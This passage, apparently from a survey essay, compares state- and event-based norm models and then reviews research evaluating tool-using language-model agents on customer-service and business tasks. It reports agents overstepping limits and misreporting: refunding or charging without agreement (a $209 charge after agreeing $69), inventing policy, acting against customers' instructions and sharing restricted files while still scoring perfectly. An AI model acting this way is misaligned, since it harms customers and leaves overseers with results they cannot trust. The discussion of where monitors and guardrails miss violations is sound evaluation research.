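The translation is also practical. De Nicola and Vaandrager report in *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation* (1995) that, with small changes, it allowed an existing CTL model checker to check ACTL, the action-based version of CTL, in linear time. *An action based framework for verifying logical and behavioural properties*, by De Nicola, Fantechi and colleagues, describes a verification system built on two existing tools in this way.

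However, the result assumes that the designer has the complete transition system and may change it. It also allows any formula of the logic, whereas many norm languages have a fixed form, such as a trigger, a required condition and a deadline. It preserves only whether a formula is true, not who is responsible or how many fines are due.

De Vos and colleagues' claim therefore holds if the designer cannot add to the recorded facts, if some events have unknown effects, or if the norm language is too limited to express the translated norm. It also holds for norms like the refund rule when the memory is finite. The claim fails for any property that these temporal logics can express if the designer has a complete finite model and can extend both it and the norm language. Their weaker claim that translation puts a heavy burden on the designer is easier to defend.

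### A separate state for the norms

In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) keep the extra memory outside the environment. Their normative system is a tuple $(Q, \delta_n, \delta_u, q_0)$, where $Q$ is a set of normative states and $q_0$ is the initial one. The function $\delta_n$ takes the current environment state and normative state and returns the joint actions that the norms forbid, while $\delta_u$ updates the normative state each time the environment reaches a new state.

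An example shows why the norms need their own state. A producer can serve one customer at a time, and two customers keep asking for the same product. The designer wants every request to be met eventually. If the norms depend only on the environment state, there are three options whenever both customers are waiting:

- Forbid serving the first customer, who then never gets the product.
- Forbid serving the second, with the same result for that customer.
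- Forbid neither, which lets the producer serve the same customer every time.

If the normative state records whose turn it is, the norms can require the producer to alternate. The situation in the shop is the same each time, but the norms forbid a different act.

Deciding whether a suitable normative system exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases require exponential time. The problem is NP-complete for norms without their own state. The number of normative states a system needs can also grow exponentially.

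The norms in this model restrict acts, but $\delta_u$ depends only on states. If the buyer and the parent company can each settle an invoice with the same resulting state, the norms that apply afterwards cannot depend on which of them paid. Adding the joint action as an input to $\delta_u$ would remove this limit. Agents also cannot perform forbidden actions, so violations are impossible in the model. Huang and colleagues leave softer norms to future work.

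A normative state creates a problem for newcomers, who cannot see it. In another example, a new customer knows that the producer either serves customers in a fixed rotation or keeps a queue, and can observe only who is waiting. If everyone requests the product again right after receiving it, the two systems look identical. A newcomer who can cancel and resubmit a request can find out which system applies by doing so at least twice. Deciding whether a newcomer will always learn the norms takes polynomial time, but deciding whether there is some way to learn them is PSPACE-complete.

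### Querying the log of events

Custard takes the opposite approach and computes the status of a norm from a full record of events. Chopra and Singh, in *Custard* (2016), write norms as expressions over timestamped events in a database, and their compiler turns these expressions into database queries. Their example is an online vault for health records, which promises each patient that it will authorise a third party within a day of the patient's consent:

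```
commitment  from the vault to the patient
create      the patient signs up
detach      the patient allows access, except if revoked
discharge   the vault authorises the third party
            within one day of the patient's consent
```

Each of these clauses describes events. The commitment is violated when the *create* and *detach* events have occurred but the *discharge* event has not occurred in time. Other queries find commitments that have been created, detached or discharged, or that have expired. Events have identifying numbers, so a patient who admits three health coaches has three separate claims on the vault. A state-based norm with a single bit of memory could not record these claims separately.

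In another commitment, the vault must declare a third party "out of compliance" if that party illegally forwards data more than twice in a year. A query counts the violations in the log, so the count needs no extra fluents.

Chopra and Singh prove that a verdict in Custard never changes once the system has reached it. If a norm requires that an event not occur within 100 days, a query on day 50 gives no verdict, because the event may still occur. Totals also count only when the period ends, because a negative amount could still reduce a sum. The paper treats counts the same way, although a count can never fall. A third party that breaks the rule three times in the first month would therefore not trigger the vault's duty until the end of the year.

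The first commitment has a more serious problem because it depends on the patient not having revoked consent but sets no time limit for revocation. By the paper's definitions, the absence of an event becomes certain only when the period for that event ends, and this period never ends. Read literally, the commitment is not detached at any finite time, so the vault cannot violate it. A limit such as "not revoked within a day" would repair the commitment. The designer wanted it to depend on whether the patient's consent currently stands, which a state-based norm could test directly.

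Custard also has to keep the whole log, whereas InstAL needs only the current fluents. Custard uses a compiler to generate its queries because they are long, and even a simple authorisation takes dozens of lines.

### Institutional status for agents, events and states

In ESI, only events can count as something else. Situated artificial institutions extend this to agents and states. *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) illustrates the model with a team that manages emergencies using an interactive table. A person who checks in at the fire brigade's table counts as a firefighter, placing a certain object on the map counts as evacuating the town centre, and a centre in the emergency phase counts as insecure. Norms refer only to these statuses, so designers can change the table or the sensors without rewriting the norms.

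In the model, every agent bound by an obligation to produce an event must produce it, but an obligation to reach a state is fulfilled for everyone as soon as the state holds, whoever brought it about.

In the example, Tom, Jim and Ana are firefighters, and each must evacuate the centre while it is insecure. Tom places the object on the map and Jim sends a message, and both actions count as evacuations. Ana does nothing, so she violates her obligation when the centre becomes secure again. If the norm had instead required the centre to be in an evacuated state, one firefighter could have fulfilled the duty for all three.

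The environment data in the example list the same 50 inhabitants in the centre before and after Tom and Jim act. Both have still complied, because their actions count as evacuations. A norm about the number of people in the centre would not have been met.

An obligation also ends if the agent loses the relevant role. Ana could have avoided the violation by ceasing to count as a firefighter while the centre was insecure. De Brito and colleagues note that a designer could keep such obligations in force instead. Unlike ESI, the model has an implementation. It can combine several facts into one institutional state, but cannot yet do the same for events.

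### A checklist of norm types

Roshankish and Fornara propose four types of norm for comparing norm languages. A norm can belong to several types at once. The types concern what activates a norm, whether it binds a specific agent or a group, whether it sets a time limit, and whether it gives someone the power to create duties for others. The last row of the table adds the distinction between required acts and required conditions.

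| | ESI | Huang and colleagues | Custard | Situated artificial institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates the norm | event or state | state | event | event or state |
| Who is bound | roles, but not defined for landmarks | all agents jointly | named parties | each agent with the role |
| Time limit | not defined for landmarks | none | period in clock time | any institutional condition |
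| Power to create duties | yes | no | yes | through count-as rules |
| What the norm regulates | events and conditions | acts | events | events and conditions |

The third type has variants that the table does not show. A student who misses an assignment deadline can no longer fulfil the obligation, but a driver who misses the Milan deadline still owes the fee as well as a fine. Roshankish and Fornara call the driver's duty a standing obligation. In situated artificial institutions, a violated norm can similarly have a repair condition with its own time limit. In Custard, a violation can trigger a second commitment.

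A designer can write some norms as either type. For example, a rule might forbid littering when there is a bin within 50 metres. The designer can treat the nearby bin as a state that activates the norm, or as part of the forbidden act, "littering within 50 metres of a bin". The second version takes less work to monitor, because the monitor checks for a bin only when someone drops litter. The first lets an agent find out before acting whether the ban applies.

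All four types assume that norms regulate actions, so the checklist has no item on whether a language can express a norm that requires a condition. However, one of Roshankish and Fornara's own examples moves from regulating an action to regulating a condition. They start with the rule that students must return to their classrooms within five minutes of the bell. To make monitoring easier, they replace it with a rule that students may not remain in the courtyard after those five minutes. "Remaining" is phrased as an act, but a monitor can check it by looking at who is in the courtyard. The two rules are not equivalent, since a student who goes home when the bell rings breaks the first but not the second.

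## Tool-using language-model agents: checking the final state or the record of actions

In the systems described so far, designers write norms in a formal language. Companies that use large language models as agents usually write their rules in English and put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. The agent talks to a customer and calls tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The log of messages and tool calls is a trace, and the database the tools change is part of the state.

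τ²-bench, which Victor Barres and colleagues published in 2025, tests such agents on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, explain that the benchmark compares the final database and the agent's communication with criteria that people wrote for each task. The agent scores 1 if both are correct and 0 otherwise. This scoring does not cover rules about how the agent reaches the result, such as a duty to get the customer's confirmation, to verify the customer's identity before changing an account, or to use a calculator tool for sums.

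### One refund in three conversations

Suppose a shop has two rules. The agent must get the customer to agree to the amount and the payment method before it issues a refund, and the total refunded on an order must never exceed the order's price. A customer asks for a refund on headphones that cost $120. In each of the following conversations, the agent makes the same tool call, `refund(order_518, 120, card)`.

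| Conversation | What happens | Total refunded | Customer must agree first | Refunds must not exceed the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal refund | The agent names the amount and the card, the customer agrees, and the agent issues the refund | $120 | kept | kept |
| Unconfirmed refund | The agent issues the refund and then tells the customer | $120 | broken | kept |
| Double refund | The customer agrees and the agent issues the refund, but a colleague already refunded the order yesterday | $240 | kept | broken |

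The normal refund and the unconfirmed refund leave the database in the same state, and in both the agent tells the customer that $120 is on its way, so τ²-bench would give both a perfect score. It would catch the double refund, because the correct database for that task contains only one refund. Checking the conversation for the customer's agreement would catch the unconfirmed refund but miss the double refund, because the transcript does not mention the colleague.

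Researchers who study these failures mostly call their rules policies or specifications. Calling the confirmation rule an event-based norm and the refund limit a state-based norm is an interpretation that connects their results to the literature on norms. The papers do not make this comparison.

### Violations behind a perfect score

Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex, a tool that checks the whole trace. A language model, GPT-5 mini, first extracts rules from the system prompt and the tool descriptions. In the paper's airline example, it finds 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about transitions, meaning the order or combination of actions. AgentPex can also list forbidden pairs of consecutive tool calls, and it predicts a plan for the task. GPT-5 mini then compares the trace with each set of rules and scores it from 0 to 100.

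In the example, a customer called Sophia has seven flight reservations and thinks she booked some by mistake. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finds two duplicates and cancels them, which earns a perfect score on τ²-bench. AgentPex gives the trace a score of 85. Four of the agent's messages contain both text for the customer and a tool call, which the airline's rules forbid. The agent also comments that Sophia's itinerary makes more sense now, although the rules ban subjective remarks. It does not look up the reservations again to verify the cancellations, but that step comes from the predicted plan. A language model generated the plan as a good procedure, so an agent that departs from it has not necessarily broken an airline rule.

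Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in 58 of 140 traces, and 48 of those 58 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. This figure depends heavily on the rule against combining text with a tool call. Across all 140 traces, violations of this rule account for 449 of the 723 violations that the paper counts, and the paper appears to report them in 128 traces. If so, at most 12 of the perfect traces were free of them, so they occurred in at least 46 of the 48 perfect traces with a violation. Without that rule, the share could be far below 83%.

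Combining text with a tool call will rarely harm a customer, but some of the less common violations could. Claude did arithmetic in its reply 11 times instead of calling the required calculator, which risks a wrong total. Another model in the study, o4-mini, changed accounts 7 times without verifying the customer's identity, but its average τ²-bench score was close to Claude's, at 38.6% against 41.4%.

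Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, released in 2024, and its most common violation may be specific to that model. AgentPex found only 29 instances of it in GPT-4.1's traces and none in o4-mini's. To test AgentPex, people checked 13 violations it had flagged under the output rules and confirmed all of them, but this sample is small and comes only from the telecoms tasks.

### Six requirements for a clean success

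In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) study newer models and violations that often matter more to the customer. They use the airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Three models from 2025, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted each task four times. GPT-5 also judged whether each trace met six requirements. The examples in the table come from airline tasks on which the agent got a perfect score.

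| Requirement | What the judge compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | actions with the policy | Kimi sends a refund to a gift card after the customer chose a certificate, without asking again |
| Policy faithfulness | statements about the policy with the policy | Kimi invents a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | claims and commitments with tool calls | GPT-5 does not make a transfer that the customer has confirmed |
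| Data faithfulness | statements with the data from the tools | Kimi gives the departure time of an 11 p.m. flight as 5 p.m. |
| Intent adherence | actions with the customer's instructions | GPT-5 transfers a customer who has refused a transfer |
| Question fulfilment | the customer's questions with the answers | GPT-5 transfers a customer before answering a question |

Procedure-Aware Evaluation, as Cao and colleagues call their method, counts a success only if the agent meets all six requirements:

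$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

Here $U$ is the benchmark's own score, and each $I$ is 1 if the agent meets the requirement and 0 if not. A single violation therefore reduces the result to 0. The paper calls a success with a violation a "corrupt success".

| Model | Retail: success rate | Retail: without violations | Airline: success rate | Airline: without violations |
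|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The share of successes that were corrupt ranged from 27% (GPT-5) to 78% (Mistral on airline tasks). Counting violations also changes the ranking, since Mistral beats Kimi on retail tasks only by the original score. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but on only 24% without a violation.

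In one of Mistral's airline conversations, a customer wanted to upgrade a ticket, and the agent told him it would cost $69. He agreed to pay that amount from his gift card, but the agent charged the card $209. The benchmark still gave the agent a perfect score, because the final database contained the right cabin, passenger and bags, all paid for with the right card.

Not every corrupt success is this serious. The method treats an incorrect remark about insurance the same as an unapproved charge, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Most of the violations concern something other than a forbidden action. In the airline tasks, policy compliance failures account for 35% of the violations in GPT-5's corrupt successes, 30% in Kimi's and 24% in Mistral's. False statements about policies or data make up a large part of the rest. A false statement is an event, but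 the judge must know the policy or data it misreports to recognize it as false.

Using GPT-5 to judge its own traces could introduce bias, so Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. This suggests few false alarms but does not show how many violations the judge missed. The method also needs an explicit policy for two of its requirements. In discussing this limit, the paper uses "norms" to mean experts' unwritten standards, which the method does not cover.

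Their review also found mistakes in how the benchmark judges the final state. In one task, the airline's rules do not allow the customer to cancel her basic economy ticket, so the correct final database is unchanged. Mistral agreed to cancel the ticket, but the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could call the tool. The database was unchanged, and the agent got a perfect score. In the same task, GPT-5 refused the cancellation and offered to book a new flight, which the rules allow. It also got a perfect score, but only because the conversation again ended early. If it had made the booking the customer wanted, the database would have changed and the score would have been 0.

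### The same action in two different states

The double refund has the opposite problem, because the tool call and the conversation before it look acceptable but the state of the order makes the refund wrong. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether automated checks can detect violations of this kind in business tasks.

The core of the benchmark is 100 risky cases, each paired with a harmless case that ends in the same action. In one pair, an agent publishes a promotional update to a product page. The shop's policy requires prior approval, which the agent has only in the harmless case. Other pairs differ in who will receive a message, what information the agent has collected along the way, or whether the agent is still changing what the user asked it to change.

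The main experiment compares two checks that both use the language model GPT-4o-mini. The first receives the policies and the final action, including its arguments and any visible content. The second also receives the user's request, the earlier steps and background information such as approval records. It reconstructs the facts that matter for the policy and then judges the action. The first check detected 9% of the violations. The second detected 96% and accepted 94% of the harmless twins.

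Four other language models gave similar results, detecting 7% to 13% of violations from the action alone and 88% to 97% with the state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) detected the most violations with the state but accepted only 82% of the harmless twins. Two people labelled cases independently and agreed closely with each other and with the main auditor.

The size of the gap is partly due to the design, since Cong and colleagues say they wrote the risky cases so that the final action would look harmless. In a control set of 24 cases where the action itself reveals the violation, both checks detected every violation. The comparison also gives one check information that the other lacks. A check that sees only the words "publish the update" cannot detect a missing approval, however well it reasons, so the result mainly shows that a checker needs access to the relevant facts.

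The benchmark includes several guardrails, programs that screen an agent's actions before they take effect. Even those with access to the earlier steps missed many state-dependent violations. One that applied fixed rules to those steps, without reconstructing the state, missed 92%. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the trace, did best but missed 39%.

Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a real marketing agent at an e-commerce company. Only 8% of outcomes violated policy by the usual measure, but the audit put the "residual risk" at 61%, which the paper defines as a share of risky cases, not of all the agent's work. The audit took place afterwards and did not block any actions. It could detect violations such as a draft campaign that contained internal prices and was about to go to an outside platform.

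The paper's "state-dependent risk" differs from a state-based norm. The rule about promotional updates forbids an act, publishing, when the state meets a condition, just as the rule about occupied offices forbids a robot from moving into one. The benchmark also leaves out most rules about order. Cong and colleagues moved a case out of the core set if rearranging the earlier steps would change the verdict but not the reconstructed state. The lateness of an approval would therefore affect the verdict only if the state recorded when the approval came.

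### Simulating the next state

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases in which the agent cannot see the facts that decide whether an action is allowed. In their opening example, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet" that only managers and the personnel department may see. Neither the sheet's name nor anything else in the agent's view indicates this restriction.

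Wu and Gong's benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 cases of this kind and 60 safe ones, all set in a fictional company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. They tested five models, four of them released in 2026, and people reviewed all 600 traces.

| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases | With general policy rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
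| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

The agents in the first column had neither the rules nor the facts, so their high violation rates do not show that the models ignore rules. The system prompt also told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. When Wu and Gong added general rules to the prompt, but still no information about particular files or people, the violation rate fell from 95% to 41%. The agents still could not know which actions were forbidden, so part of this improvement probably came from greater caution. The paper counts violations in the safe cases but not refusals, so the figures do not show how many legitimate requests the agents declined.

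To detect the violations, Wu and Gong built Sentinel, a checker with its own model of the company. The model is a graph in which nodes stand for people, documents, projects and groups, and edges stand for relations between them. Each node carries facts that the agent cannot see, such as who may read a document. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel does the following:

1. It translates the action into changes to the graph. Sharing a file, for example, adds an edge from the document to the recipient.
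2. It applies the changes to a temporary copy.
3. It tests seven invariants, conditions that the changes must satisfy. One requires that recipients still be active contacts, and another that information not flow to people outside its permitted audience.
4. It allows the action, blocks it, or asks for clarification.

Suppose an agent reads a document meant for partners and then an internal financial report, and tries to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for another company. Sentinel allows both reads but adds the documents to a list for the session. Before the email goes out, Sentinel adds an edge from each listed document to Tom. The edge from the financial report breaks the rule on information flow, so Sentinel blocks the email.

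Like the fluents added in earlier sections, the list records past events. It records what the agent has read but not what the agent has used. Under the translation rule, Sentinel would also block an email to Tom about a lunch appointment if the agent had read the financial report earlier in the session.

Sentinel builds a whole new state, but its information-flow rule tests only the edges that the action would add. The rule therefore allows the agent to send Tom a public document even if he already has a confidential one. Under the green-green-green constraint on coloured transition systems, an action is similarly at fault for a new violation but not for an old one.

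Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 traces that people had labelled as violations (88%) and raised five false alarms. A filter that searched the visible content for terms such as "salary" caught only 40% of the violations. In ten of the 37 traces that Sentinel missed, it asked for clarification, which the paper does not count as detecting a violation.

These results depend on the checker having all the relevant information. The benchmark provides a complete model of the company, and Wu and Gong designed the invariants to cover the same eight types of violation that the benchmark contains. On the designed violations, Sentinel's detection rate fell from 100% to 87% on average when they removed a tenth of the people and documents from the model at random, and to 52% when they removed half. Deleting the labels that mark each person or document as internal or external reduced the rate to 40%. A real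 company would have to keep such labels up to date for every file and contact. Sentinel also checks only tool calls, so an agent could still reveal confidential information in its reply to the user.

### Covering both refund rules

None of Sentinel's seven invariants concerns refunds. To catch the double refund, a designer would add the shop's record of refunds to the graph and an invariant that the refunds on an order must not exceed its price. When the agent calls `refund(order_518, 120, card)`, the checker adds $120 to the $120 the colleague already refunded. The total of $240 exceeds the price, so the checker blocks the call. In the unconfirmed refund, the total is $120, so the checker allows the call.

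A tool like AgentPex would look for the customer's agreement in the messages before the call. It would flag the unconfirmed refund, but only after the shop had paid, because AgentPex examines finished traces and takes over two minutes per trace. Sentinel takes less than a millisecond and can run before every action.

The designer could extend the state check with a fluent that becomes true when the customer agrees to a refund. The fluent must include the amount and the payment method. With a bare *agreed*, the airline customer's consent to pay $69 would also have covered the charge of $209. The fluent must also become false when the agent issues the refund, since otherwise one "yes" would authorize several refunds. Something, probably another language model, must decide whether a reply such as "I suppose so" counts as agreement.

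The designer could check the refund limit from the trace by requiring the agent to look up earlier refunds immediately before it issues one, and forbidding the refund if the look-up finds any. The trace would then show whether the order had already been refunded. But an agent that skipped the look-up would violate this rule even if nobody had refunded the order before. The rule also fails if two agents look up the same order at the same moment, find no refunds, and both pay. A limit that the database enforces on each new refund would stop the second payment.
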